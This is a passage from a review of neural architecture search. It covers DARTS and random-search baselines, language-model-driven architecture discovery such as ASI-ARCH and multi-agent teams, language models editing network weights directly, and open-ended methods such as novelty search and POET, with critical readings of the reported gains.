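DARTS tends to fill its cells with skip connections, which have no weights and so can't learn anything. Zela, Elsken and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this with simplified search spaces in *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search*. In one, each link could be a convolution or a skip connection. DARTS chose skip connections almost everywhere, and the final networks had an average error of 4.42%. In another, each link could be a convolution or random noise. DARTS chose noise for five of the eight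 links in one kind of cell, and the error was 6.95%.

The blended network kept improving while the final architectures got worse, partly because DARTS must eventually round the blend to one operation per link. If the error rises steeply around the best blend, rounding can increase it a lot. Zela and colleagues measured this steepness during the search and stopped the search when it increased too quickly, which reduced the two errors to 3.41% and 4.17%. White and colleagues mention another proposed explanation, that the blended network relies on skip connections to carry gradients through its many layers.

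The failure can be extreme. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares methods on NAS-Bench-201, a small search space whose best architecture is known. On CIFAR-10, DARTS found networks with 54.3% accuracy, while random search reached 93.7% and the best possible result was 94.37%. Several later versions of DARTS reached 94.36%, so the flaw can be fixed.

Sharing weights between candidates causes a related problem, because a candidate's score with borrowed weights may not predict its score after separate training. *NAS-Bench-1Shot1* (2020) compared the rankings based on these two scores for DARTS and three other methods. During the search, the correlation was between −0.25 and 0.3, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

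### Random search as a rival

Early papers compared their methods with random search but often gave it very few attempts. For a language task on the Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text, the ENAS researchers tested one random architecture and the DARTS researchers tested eight. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) gave random search the same two GPU-days as DARTS. Their version trained candidates briefly, kept the best quarter, trained those four times as long, and repeated this, so it could try more than 300 architectures.

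The best network found by random search reached a perplexity of 56.4, compared with 55.7 for DARTS and 58.6 for ENAS when trained with the same code. A second version of random search, which shared weights between candidates, reached 55.5. When Li and Talwalkar repeated this second search with different random numbers, the result was 56.5, a change larger than the gap between DARTS and either version of random search. On CIFAR-10, random search with early stopping reached an error of 2.85%, close to DARTS and slightly better than ENAS.

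Random search does well when good architectures are common. The chance that 300 random picks include at least one of the best 1% is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

If the best 1% of designs are nearly as good as the best one, a cleverer method can improve little on random search. White and colleagues note that random search does poorly in large, varied search spaces, where good designs are rarer.

Li and Talwalkar also examined 12 NAS papers from leading conferences and found that none provided everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

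### How much comes from the training recipe

In *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) isolated the contribution of the search from other factors. For each combination of eight search methods and five image datasets, they trained eight architectures found by the search and eight chosen at random from the same space, using the same training procedure for both.

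In 13 of the 40 combinations, the searched architectures were worse on average than the random ones. The largest relative improvement was 2.87%, and on CIFAR-10 no method improved accuracy by more than 0.69 percentage points. These comparisons were with the average random architecture, which is easier to beat than the best of several.

Yang and colleagues then looked more closely at the DARTS search space:

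- They trained 214 random architectures, whose accuracies ranged only from 96.18% to 97.56%.
- They replaced the standard operations with deliberately inefficient ones, which shifted the accuracies by just 0.18 points.
- They trained eight random architectures with different recipes. The most elaborate recipe, which included more varied training images, longer training and wider layers, improved accuracy by more than three points over the simplest.
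- Under the best recipe, one of these random architectures reached 98.15%, only 0.25 points below the best published result at the time.

A search space can thus contain 10¹⁸ architectures that mostly perform about equally well. Most of the quality came from how people arranged the cells and trained the networks.

Other results fit this pattern. Cutout, a training trick that blanks out part of each image, lowered NASNet-A's error on CIFAR-10 from 3.41% to 2.65%, a larger change than any difference between the search methods in the table above. On the Penn Treebank, the best cell from Zoph and Le's controller reached a perplexity of 62.4, beating the previous record by 3.6 points. Within a few years, better training had brought the LSTM, a hand-designed cell from 1997, down to 57.3.

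This criticism applies most strongly to easy tasks and narrow search spaces. The best architecture in NAS-Bench-201 beats a standard hand-designed network by only 0.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10, but by 3.7 points on a harder dataset with 120 categories, where the hand-designed network reaches 43.6% accuracy.

### Searching wider spaces

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) used no ready-made layers. Its candidates were short programs made of basic mathematical operations, such as adding numbers or multiplying tables of numbers. Each program had one part to set up its memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from examples. Starting from empty programs, the evolutionary search produced both a two-layer neural network and the gradient descent used to train it. It later added refinements such as averaging the weights over the course of training.

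Here evolution produced the learning rule as well as the network, which goes further than most NAS. But its main discoveries were small versions of known methods. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) describes the cost of this approach as prohibitive.

*einspace* (Ericsson and colleagues, 2024) generates architectures with a grammar, a few rules for expanding modules. A module can become two modules in sequence, several side by side, or a single operation, and each new module can expand in the same way. These rules can produce convolutional networks, transformers and many mixtures of the two.

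Jeong and colleagues, whose own system has a language model design the search space, compared it with einspace on ten varied tasks, including audio tagging and predicting fluid flow. The einspace search started from a hand-designed image network and tested 500 architectures per task. It improved on the starting network in seven tasks and did worse in three. On satellite images, for example, the error fell from 15.49% to 12.55%. But networks that experts had designed for each task did better than einspace in seven of the ten.

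Gains are therefore easier to find when the starting design doesn't suit the task. A wider search space also includes many more bad architectures, and a few hundred tests cover almost none of it. Ericsson and colleagues found that starting from human designs helped, so the search still depended on human knowledge even though the grammar allowed architectures very different from existing ones.

### Searches on transformers

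*The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) also applied evolution to the transformer, starting from the original design and testing candidates on English-to-German translation. At about 7 million weights, the evolved design scored 0.7 points higher than the original on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures similarity to human translations. The evolved design also matched the large version of the original transformer with 37.6% fewer weights.

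*Primer* (So and colleagues, 2021) searched for transformers that learn to predict text with less computation. Most of the benefit came from two simple changes. One squares the output of ReLU, a common function that turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive numbers unchanged, so 3 becomes 9 and −3 becomes 0. The other adds small convolutions that combine information from neighbouring tokens. With about 500 million weights, the resulting model needed roughly a quarter of the training computation of a comparable transformer.

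A design that works in one setting often loses its advantage elsewhere. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang and colleagues, 2021) retested many proposed changes, including the Evolved Transformer, and found that most brought no meaningful improvement. The simplest discovery, squared ReLU, has lasted better, and NVIDIA later used it in its Nemotron language models.

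Searches before the transformer had mixed results too. Zoph and Le replaced the LSTM in Google's translation system with their Penn Treebank cell, without retuning the system, and its score rose by 0.5 BLEU points. The cell that DARTS found on the Penn Treebank beat a hand-designed LSTM there but did worse than it on WikiText-2, a larger collection of text, with a perplexity of 69.6 compared with the LSTM's 65.9.

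### Making trained language models cheaper to run

A more practical use of NAS is to start with a trained language model and search for a version that takes less compute to run. Most of the original weights remain useful, so each candidate doesn't have to be trained from scratch.

NVIDIA's *Puzzle* (2024) works this way. Each layer of a transformer has an attention block, which lets tokens draw information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. For every layer, Puzzle considers six versions of the first block and nine of the second. Some are smaller than the original, and one option is to remove the block. That gives 6 × 9 = 54 combinations per layer, and for a model with 80 layers

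54⁸⁰ ≈ 4 × 10¹³⁸ architectures

Puzzle trains each replacement separately to imitate the original block, so it needs to train at most (6 + 9) × 80 = 1,200 blocks rather than test whole architectures. It then measures how much each replacement harms the model and calculates the best combination within given limits on speed and memory. This calculation adds the harms from individual replacements, which only approximates their combined effect, so the chosen model needs further training.

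NVIDIA used Puzzle to reduce a Llama model from 70 billion weights to 51 billion. The smaller model produced text about 2.2 times as fast and kept 98.4% of the original's accuracy. In 2025, the company used the same method to reduce another model from 405 billion weights to 253 billion.

Other searches focus on attention, which needs more computation and memory as texts get longer. In full attention, the model stores information about every earlier token and uses all of it to process each new one. Linear attention replaces this growing store with a fixed-size summary, which takes less computation and memory but can lose details. A hybrid model uses full attention only in some layers. If a 28-layer model keeps full attention in two layers, the growing store shrinks to a fourteenth of its size, but there are 378 ways to choose those two layers.

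*Jet-Nemotron* (2025), also from NVIDIA, used a search to make this choice in a trained model and then compared several kinds of linear attention for the remaining layers. The feed-forward weights stayed fixed during the search. The resulting model, with about 2 billion weights, matched or exceeded the accuracy of similar-sized models such as Qwen3 and generated text up to 53.6 times as fast. The largest speed gains came with very long texts. People also designed a new attention block for the model, so the search produced only part of the improvement.

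Later searches need less computation and are more specialised. *DASH* (2026) uses a gradient-based search, which takes minutes on a single GPU, to choose where to use each kind of attention. *Neural Attention Search Linear* (2026) chooses the kind of attention for individual tokens instead of whole layers.

*Distill-then-Replace* (2026) searches for a separate hybrid for each task. It covered three language models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, three kinds of linear attention and 18 tasks, for a total of 162 combinations. The best hybrid matched or beat the original model in 132 of them. The best arrangement differed between tasks, so a general-purpose model can't have the ideal layers for all of them. Replacing more layers made the models faster but often less accurate.

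## What do language models find when they design neural networks?

The searches in the previous section chose among architectures that people had defined in advance. A language model can instead write an architecture as computer code, so in principle it can propose any network that a person could program. Several research groups have built systems around this ability, and most of them repeat the same four steps:

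1. The language model reads the code of an earlier architecture and the results of past experiments.
2. It writes a new architecture and explains why the change should help.
3. The system trains a small version of the network and tests it.
4. The result joins the record, and the model proposes again.

The language model's own weights stay the same throughout. Its proposals can improve over time only because it has more results to read.

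### The ASI-ARCH loop

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, ran this loop 1,773 times with a system called ASI-ARCH. They were looking for a better form of linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size memory of a text instead of one that grows. They revised the paper in October 2026 and added further tests.

The search started from DeltaNet, a human design. Simpler forms of linear attention add each new item to the memory. DeltaNet first looks up what the memory already returns for that item, then adds only the difference between that and the correct value. If the memory returns 3 and the correct value is 5, DeltaNet adds 2 to get 5, while the simpler forms would add 5 and get 8.

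ASI-ARCH divides the work among agents, which are language models with separate instructions and tools. One agent writes each new design using a parent design from the ten best so far, four more designs from the next 40, and notes from a library that condenses about 100 research papers. Checks then reject faulty code and ideas too similar to earlier ones. The system trains a network with 20 million weights on a billion tokens. If the training crashes, a debugging agent reads the error message and repairs the code. Another agent compares the result with those of related designs and records which changes seem to have helped.

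The score that decides which designs survive is

fitness = ⅓ × (σ(reduction in training error) + σ(gain on benchmarks) + judge's score)

Here σ is an S-shaped function that flattens large improvements. The judge is another language model, which rates the design's novelty, efficiency and elegance from 0 to 1. As the search went on, the flattening made further measured gains count for less, so the judge's rating had more influence.

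The system also discarded any design whose training error was more than 10% below DeltaNet's. Such a large drop usually means that a faulty network has access to the words it is supposed to predict. This is a sensible precaution, but it would also have rejected a real improvement of that size.

### From 1,773 experiments to five designs

Of the 1,773 small networks, 1,350 beat DeltaNet and passed the other filters. That is about three-quarters, so the bar was fairly low. Xu and colleagues retrained about 150 of these designs with 340 million weights, and 105 led the comparison at that size. Those 105 beat Gated DeltaNet, a later version of DeltaNet whose memory can also fade, by 0.27 to 2.48 percentage points.

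The researchers then retrained five of the 105, using 1.3 billion weights and 15 billion tokens for each. The whole project took about 20,000 GPU-hours, or 830 GPU-days. The table shows average accuracy in per cent for the largest networks. Mamba2 is another human design with a fixed-size memory.

| Design | Eight benchmarks used in the search | Six new benchmarks | All 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 |
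| Gated DeltaNet | 55.09 | 44.28 | 50.46 |
| Mamba2 | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 |
| Best of the five new designs | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 |
| Average of the five new designs | 56.53 | 45.03 | 51.60 |

The best new design gained 0.97 points over DeltaNet, while Mamba2 gained 0.34, which is why the paper describes the new design's improvement as nearly three times as large.

### Choosing winners on the same benchmarks

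A search that tests many designs and keeps the best will partly select for luck. If 150 designs are equally good and chance typically shifts each score by half a point, the highest score will be about 1.3 points too high. Retraining the winners removes the luck of a particular training run, but the search may still have favoured designs that happen to suit its benchmarks.

The six new benchmarks test for this. The five designs beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.77 points on the benchmarks used in the search, but by only 0.29 on the new ones. Xu and colleagues take the second figure as confirmation that the gains are real, but it is a small margin to rely on without error bars, which the paper doesn't give for these scores. One of the new benchmarks has only 120 questions, so a single answer moves the six-benchmark average by 0.14 points, and two answers would account for almost the whole gain.

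The table contains another sign of noise. Gated DeltaNet did better than DeltaNet at 340 million weights but worse at 1.3 billion, and about four-fifths of the difference at the larger size came from one benchmark of yes-or-no questions. The claim of a threefold gain also relies on comparing the best of five new designs with a single version of Mamba2. The average new design was only 0.22 points ahead of Mamba2, and one of the five scored below it.

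The new designs also run more slowly and use more memory. They trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and processed prompts 41% to 48% more slowly. Peak memory use rose from 11.4 gigabytes to between 16.3 and 22.8. Every network trained on the same amount of text, so the slower designs received more computing time. DeltaNet could have trained on about 29% more text in the average time they took.

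There is still some evidence of a real improvement. All five designs predicted Wikipedia text better than DeltaNet, with perplexities between 15.77 and 16.65 compared with 17.00. When the system turned its findings into general design rules and applied them to three other kinds of network, average scores rose by 0.14, 0.35 and 2.05 points. ASI-ARCH most likely found designs that are modestly better in quality but slower and use more memory.

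### Old ideas in new combinations

The first version of the paper was titled *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*. AlphaGo defeated one of the world's best Go players in 2016, partly with moves experts had not expected. The comparison suggests that ASI-ARCH had gone beyond human designers in a similar way.

The revised paper reports more ordinary results. Xu and colleagues had a language model classify the source of each part of every design. In the 105 leading designs, 48.6% of the ideas came from the human literature, 44.8% came from the system's analysis of its own experiments, and 6.6% were original. In the other designs, 10.4% of the ideas were original, so the more original designs were less likely to succeed. These figures are rough, because a language model can't easily distinguish a new idea from one it absorbed in training.

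Most of the winning designs send information along several parallel paths and use gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of each signal passes. In earlier designs, the gate values often add up to 1, so opening one gate partly closes the others. The best new design gives each path an independent gate, so a path for nearby words and a path for distant ones can both be fully open. Designs with more exotic parts, such as mechanisms inspired by physics, rarely reached the top group.

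The "AlphaGo moment" claim therefore has little support. A gain of less than one point over a published baseline, made mostly from known parts, resembles the work of a competent research group. The revised paper has a plainer title, but it still reports that the number of discoveries grew steadily with the number of experiments and showed no sign of leveling off. Every design above a fixed threshold counts as a discovery, so the total could keep rising even if the best designs had stopped improving.

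*ASI-Evolve* (2026), from the same group, extends the approach to training data and learning algorithms. Its architecture figures are the same as ASI-ARCH's: 1,773 rounds, 1,350 candidates, 105 successful designs and a gain of 0.97 points. They appear to come from the same search, so they don't count as a replication.

Press coverage made the result sound larger. New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking* describes a model that creates better versions of itself and improves itself nearly three times faster than a human. That comparison comes from benchmark gains of 0.97 and 0.34 points, which don't measure speed. The models that wrote the code also did not change. In the same article, Xu says humans always propose the initial purpose and the core ideas.

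Some of the human preparation may be unnecessary. When Xu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 compile the library of research notes, a short search using it reached a score of 2.55 out of 3, compared with 2.52 using the human-compiled library. That difference is smaller than the one between two runs with the human-compiled library. But the AI-compiled library still consisted of notes on published papers.

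### Handing over to an ordinary search

A language model can also do part of the work and leave the rest to an older method. Jeong and colleagues tested this with AgentNAS. The model first proposes and refines complete networks, using at most 160 tests. It then divides the best one into as many as 20 slots and writes up to eight interchangeable modules for each. This gives at most 8²⁰ ≈ 10¹⁸ combinations, about as many as in the DARTS search space, but the model designs these modules for one task. Regularised evolution then searches the combinations in up to 160 further tests.

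AgentNAS had the best result on 11 of 17 small tasks, including some for which experts had specifically designed a network. The language model's own design already beat the best published result on ten of them.

On seven tasks, the model received the data but no description of the subject. It correctly identified the subject of only one, which was predicting the results of chess games. Its networks still had an average error of 13.06% on the seven tasks, compared with 15.04% for the best of six conventional searches, chosen separately for each task. The system therefore did more than recall a known network for a named problem.

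In the searches described in the previous section, the training recipe mattered more than the architecture. Jeong and colleagues checked whether this was true of their search by keeping the model's first design and changing only how it trained. On a task with tiled images, this reduced the error from 69.6% to 57.2%, and changing the architecture as well reduced it to 11.2%. Architecture mattered more than training on five of the six tasks in this check, probably because the first designs suited those tasks badly.

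The language model's designs improved quickly and then reached a plateau. In several cases, switching to the evolutionary search at that point produced a better network than testing the same number of further proposals from the model. The two methods can complement each other, as they did on the chess task. One language model designed a network with a separate branch for each type of piece, another designed a general transformer, and a third designed a convolutional network. The evolutionary search kept the main structure of each network but added gates to the transformer and the convolutional network, which had none.

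The second stage helped unevenly, however. Jeong and colleagues repeated six tasks ten times each, and evolution brought a statistically significant improvement on three. On the other three, the average error was slightly higher after evolution. The count of 11 out of 17 comes from a single run per task, and at least one of those runs was lucky. The error on a task with images projected onto a sphere was 38.7% in that run but averaged 45.2% over ten.

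Some weaker language models could design good networks but failed to build a usable set of modules. All the tasks had to fit on a GPU with 11 gigabytes of memory, so they provide little evidence about designing large language models.

### Ten weeks with a single agent

A plateau also appeared when one agent did all the research. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) left an agent to improve an image network for about ten weeks, during which it went through roughly 100 ideas and 2,400 GPU-hours. Most image transformers use attention to compare parts of a picture, but this one could use it only to compare channels, the features the network extracts from the whole picture. The researchers chose this unusual restriction so that the agent couldn't copy a standard recipe.

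Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 69.67% to 96.59%. The first idea the agent kept was to add a feed-forward block to each attention block, as ordinary transformers do. This accounted for 21.41 of the 26.92 points gained, or about 80%. Most of the progress therefore came almost at once, from repairing a weak starting point.

The next 12 ideas brought further gains, but only six of the 29 after that helped, by an average of 0.17 points each. The agent kept producing plausible variations but had no reliable way to recognise that this kind of change was exhausted. Later in the project, it wrote in its notes that it needed a fundamentally different approach, then proposed another small variation.

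The rules of the experiment encouraged this behaviour. After each test, the agent kept the change if accuracy improved and reversed it if not. Suppose that two changes each reduce accuracy by 0.2 points on their own but raise it by a full point together. The agent would reverse the first change before trying the second. It also worked on one design at a time and couldn't return to an earlier version to try another direction. Such a rule limits an agent to small steps that each improve accuracy, however imaginative its ideas are.

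Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of the caution to this rule and some of it to the model. After a bold idea failed, for instance, the agent made only safe proposals for several turns, although the instructions allowed another bold attempt. They did not test the same agent under different rules, so how much each contributed is their judgement.

The first plateau ended when the researchers gave the agent access to scientific papers and encouraged it to change the network's code. The share of ideas that changed the code, rather than just the settings, rose from 5% to 76%. The researchers changed the agent's instructions and resources at the same time, so nobody can say which change mattered most. Successful ideas after that still brought only small gains, averaging 0.19 points.

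On ImageNet, a much harder task, only two of 18 ideas helped, and accuracy rose from 77.65% to 77.91%. Before this phase, the researchers had given the agent five possible directions, and its ideas included adaptations of all five. The study covered one run of one agent, with no human doing the same job for comparison, so it can't show how common these patterns are.

### Keeping weaker designs

In *EvoTreeNAD*, Yu, Jiu and colleagues (2026) tested an alternative to keeping only the latest winning design. Their system stores every design in a family tree and repeatedly chooses which branch to extend. It ranks each branch by the average score of its best designs.

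For example, one branch might contain two designs that score 0.9 and eight that score 0.3, while another contains ten that score 0.5. The second branch has the higher plain average (0.5 against 0.42), but the first ranks higher if only the best fifth of each branch counts (0.9 against 0.5). The system can also return to a neglected branch if the top-ranked one stops producing good descendants.

Yu and colleagues compared four strategies on CIFAR-10, with the same language model and three runs of 100 designs each:

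| Strategy | Average accuracy of the best design in each run |
|---|---|
| Independent designs, with no feedback | 96.71% |
| Continue only from the best new design | 96.77% |
| Choose branches by the average of all members | 96.32% |
| Choose branches by their best members | 97.25% |

Following only the best new design was barely better than writing 100 unconnected designs. This supports Safdar and Saadeldin's suspicion that the rules around an agent can waste much of what it learns. But even the best strategy scored only about half a point higher than unconnected designs, partly because CIFAR-10 leaves little room for improvement.

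In longer runs, EvoTreeNAD found a network with an error of 2.05%, give or take 0.06 points. The system started with no design and no human-made search space. Its search took 0.63 GPU-days, compared with 3,150 for regularised evolution in 2018. But ProxylessNAS, a gradient-based search from 2019, had already reached 2.08% with a smaller network. The language model thus removed much of the human preparation and produced a network about as accurate as one from seven years earlier. Yu and colleagues hid the dataset's name from the model, but it could still draw on its general knowledge of image networks.

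### A team of sixteen agents

In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) returned to the problem ASI-ARCH had studied, with a stronger language model and a fairer comparison. They used 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra and gave each a different scientific background, such as adaptive filtering or dynamical systems. Each agent kept private notes but could read the results of every experiment.

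The team had 80 turns, and each turn went to the agent with the highest value of

Aᵢ = r̄ᵢ + c√(ln N/Nᵢ)

Here r̄ᵢ is the agent's average reward, Nᵢ is the number of turns it has had, N is the total number of turns, and c sets the strength of exploration. The average and both counts give recent turns more weight than old ones. An agent earned a reward only if its design beat the best one so far. The second term favours agents that have had few turns. With 20 turns in total, it is 1.73c for an agent that has had one turn and 0.87c for an agent that has had four.

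The team trained 63 candidate networks with about 150 million weights. Its best design, Context-First DeltaNet, adds a second memory to Gated DeltaNet-2, a human design from 2026. The new memory contributes the same background information whatever the network is looking up. When the two memories together make a wrong prediction, the new one adjusts first, then the original corrects the remaining error.

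Four agents contributed to this design. One proposed the second memory, another changed what it represented, and a third, with a background in adaptive filtering, rescaled its corrections. The next version adjusted the original memory first, which improved text prediction but harmed reasoning and retrieval. The fourth agent reversed the order. The failed version was useful because the shared record kept it visible to later agents, whereas a rule that kept only improvements would have hidden it.

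Liu and colleagues gave every architecture the same number of training FLOPs, so a more expensive design trained on less text. They also rejected designs that took at least 20% longer per training step than the baseline. At 1.3 billion weights, the new design came first in every category:

| Test | Gated DeltaNet-2 | Best human design in each test | Context-First DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) | 16.05 | 16.05 | 15.74 |
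| Common-sense reasoning | 52.65% | 53.90% | 54.53% |
| Finding planted facts in a text | 66.86% | 66.86% | 67.29% |
| Finding answers in real documents | 32.52% | 33.17% | 33.41% |

These results are more convincing than ASI-ARCH's because they do not depend on extra computation and because the search never used the test with real documents. The improvements are still small, especially compared with the best human design in each test. Scores during the search were also a poor guide to the size of the improvements. At 150 million weights, the score rose from 28.9% to 50.0% on a quick version of the test with planted facts, but only from 25.8% to 29.8% on the full test.

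The researchers also changed how the team worked. The full team scored 1.04 on their combined measure of improvement over the baseline. The team scored 0.54 without the different backgrounds, 0.56 without private notes, and 0.76 with turns in a fixed order. Each version ran only once, so a lucky idea could explain some of the difference. The full team found its best design on turn 68 of 80.

### Writing the weights directly

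In all these systems, the language model writes the architecture and gradient descent sets the weights. On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues at MIT published *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a blog post about a language model that changes another network's weights itself.

A Chinese news report, IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, describes the main experiment. GPT-6 Astra examined a language model with about 800 million weights, which often repeated itself until it ran out of space. Of 96 initial answers to mathematics problems, 85 ended this way. Astra traced the repetition to two layers and changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. Astra could run the model on practice problems up to 50 times, but it used no gradient descent. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

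This edit mostly let the model use abilities it already had. When Astra tried to improve a smaller model that rarely repeated itself, the score rose only from 6.8% to 7.7%.

The repair changed only existing weights, so it did not alter the wiring. According to *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), Astra also filled in networks whose weights were all zero, and the results played games better than networks that had trained for 100 million steps. In those networks, the language model chose the effective wiring by choosing which weights to change, though only within the architecture that people had supplied.

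*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) describes 21 networks that another team had produced in this way for language tasks. In these networks, 99% of the weights were exactly zero, and 95% of the rest were small integers or powers of two. The hand-built XOR network at the start had similar weights, 1 and −2. The paper suggests that the language model first solves the task as a set of rules and then expresses those rules as weights, so the result is a program in the form of a network.

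That would explain both the strengths and the limits of the method. In the same paper, language models that had the rules of an unpublished game wrote networks that could play new levels of it. The written networks generalised better than networks trained on the levels available to the language models. But a single PPO update destroyed most of one written network's success. Most large networks learn tasks whose rules nobody can state, and this method offers no obvious way to write such networks.

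Precision is another difficulty. *WeightBench* (2026), a test of this skill, found that language models could write small control networks from scratch, but often caused damage elsewhere when they tried to repair a specific fault or compress a large model. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* notes that the networks in the MIT experiments were thousands of times smaller than Astra. It also quotes Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford University, who thinks Astra was probably able to do this only because its training included earlier experiments in which people edited weights.

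## What would keep the growth going without a fixed goal?

In nearly all the experiments so far, people chose a score and used a search to raise it. Such a search can make no further progress once it reaches the maximum. Most initial populations of MorphoNAS genomes, for example, already contained a perfect pole-balancing network, so evolution could not raise the best score.

A search can also stop far below the maximum, at a design that every small change makes worse. A score is deceptive if raising it leads to such dead ends. Other scores don't guide the search. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, mentions breeding bacteria for high marks in IQ tests. All the bacteria would get the same mark, so selection would have no differences to act on until something almost as clever as a child had evolved. Rewarding measurable progress can also steer a search the wrong way. The microwave oven came out of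 radar research, and rewarding engineers for slightly faster ways of heating food would probably not have led to it.

### Rewarding whatever is new

Novelty search ignores the goal and rewards each candidate for behaving differently from earlier ones. A candidate's novelty is

ρ(x) = (1/k) × (dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ))

Here x is the candidate's behaviour, and μ₁ to μₖ are the k most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of past discoveries. The researchers choose how to describe behaviours and measure the distance between them. If the candidates are two-legged robots, falling over in a new way earns a reward at first. Once the archive contains many kinds of fall, a robot has to stay upright to do anything new.

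The method's inventors tested it on simulated maze-running robots controlled by networks that NEAT had evolved. They described each robot's behaviour by where it finished, and measured the difference between two behaviours as the squared distance between their finishing places. With k = 2, a robot that finishes 3 units from one earlier finishing place and 5 units from another has a novelty of (9 + 25)/2 = 17. For comparison, they also ran NEAT with random selection and with the obvious score, which was closeness to the exit. In the harder maze, several dead ends came close to the exit, and the real route first led away from it.

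| What selection rewarded | Easier maze, runs solved | Harder maze, runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the exit | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Nothing (random selection) | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

In the harder maze, rewarding closeness was no better than selecting at random, while novelty search solved the maze after about 35,000 evaluations on average. In the easier maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 evaluations, compared with 56,000 for rewarding closeness. Its networks there averaged 25 connections, compared with 67 for the networks rewarded for closeness.

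The search worked even when the description of behaviour was very detailed or very crude. Recording 200 positions along each robot's route did not significantly slow the search. Dividing the maze into only 16 squares, and treating all robots that finished in the same square as identical, made it about three times slower.

The search did need the maze to be enclosed. When the researchers removed two outer walls, robots could wander into empty space, where there was always somewhere new to finish. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, and rewarding closeness to the exit solved it in 2. In the original maze, the walls limited the number of new things a robot could do, so looking for new places eventually meant finding the exit.

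### Novelty that an observer can learn from

Endless novelty is therefore easy to produce and often worthless. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, add a second requirement. They consider a system that produces a sequence of artifacts, such as designs, programs or trained agents, and an observer who studies them and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts, and let E stand for the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets both of these conditions:

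- **Novelty:** for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- **Learnability:** for every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

A system is novel if an observer who stops learning will always meet later artifacts that are harder to predict, and it is learnable if studying more artifacts improves the observer's predictions. Suppose an observer who has studied t artifacts predicts artifact T with an average error of T − t. After 10 artifacts, the error is 10 for the 20th and 20 for the 30th, so the system is novel. After 15 artifacts, the error for the 20th falls to 5, so the system is also learnable.

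A television that shows random static is learnable but not novel, because once an observer has learned how often each shade of grey appears, there is nothing new to discover. If someone keeps switching the television to an arbitrary new kind of static, it is novel but no longer learnable, because earlier channels give no clue to the next one.

Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. A series of aircraft designs might be open-ended for an engineering student, but a mouse could not learn from them, and an alien with far greater knowledge would find nothing new in them. It also depends on how long the observer watches. AdA, an agent that Google DeepMind trained on a space of 25 billion simulated tasks, kept acquiring new skills for about a month before the novelty began to level off. Hughes and colleagues call such a system finitely open-ended.

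No experiment can confirm a condition about every future artifact, so a test can only show that a system has not stopped yet. The learnability condition is also strict, because every additional artifact must improve the observer's predictions. Hughes and colleagues suggest a weaker version that allows a small probability of failure.

AlphaGo comes close to meeting the definition for expert human players. It trained by playing against itself, so its opponent improved whenever it did. Experts can learn from its games, yet it later found strategies that beat people who had studied its earlier ones. But all those strategies are for Go, and Clune points out that no amount of self-play in Go or simulated football would produce an agent that can drive or write poetry, because nothing in the agent's world changes except its opponent.

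### Tasks that evolve along with their solvers

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, let the tasks change too. POET keeps up to 20 obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker, and pairs each course with a neural network that controls the walker. It starts with flat ground and repeats three operations:

1. **Making new courses.** POET copies courses on which the walker already does well and makes random changes to the gaps, stumps, steps or roughness. It discards a new course if current walkers find it too easy or too hard, and gives priority to courses unlike the earlier ones.
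2. **Training.** Evolution strategies adjust each network's weights to suit its own course.
3. **Transfer.** POET tests the networks on one another's courses, and replaces a network if another does better.

To test whether the changing tasks mattered, Wang and colleagues took three courses that POET had created and solved, and trained new networks directly on each one with the same evolution strategies. The best scores from five attempts were 17.9 on wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on high stumps, well short of the 230 that counted as solving a course. The walkers typically moved forward a little and then stood still in front of an obstacle, which avoided the 100-point penalty for falling.

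A second control used a curriculum, a series of courses that began with flat ground and gradually became more like the target. It often solved the easiest target courses but failed on the two harder levels. Without transfer between courses, POET solved none of the hardest ones.

One transfer shows why. On flat ground, a walker learned to shuffle along without fully standing up. POET copied it to a course with small stumps, where it gradually learned to stand and jump. POET then moved the standing walker back to the flat course, where further training brought its score to 349. The original walker, trained for just as long, reached 309. Someone designing a curriculum for walking on flat ground would probably not have included stumps. Solutions that turn out to be useful for a different problem, like the jumping walker, are called stepping stones. For a similar reason, the language-model searches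 in the previous section did better when they kept weaker designs. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, also keeps an archive of its earlier versions.

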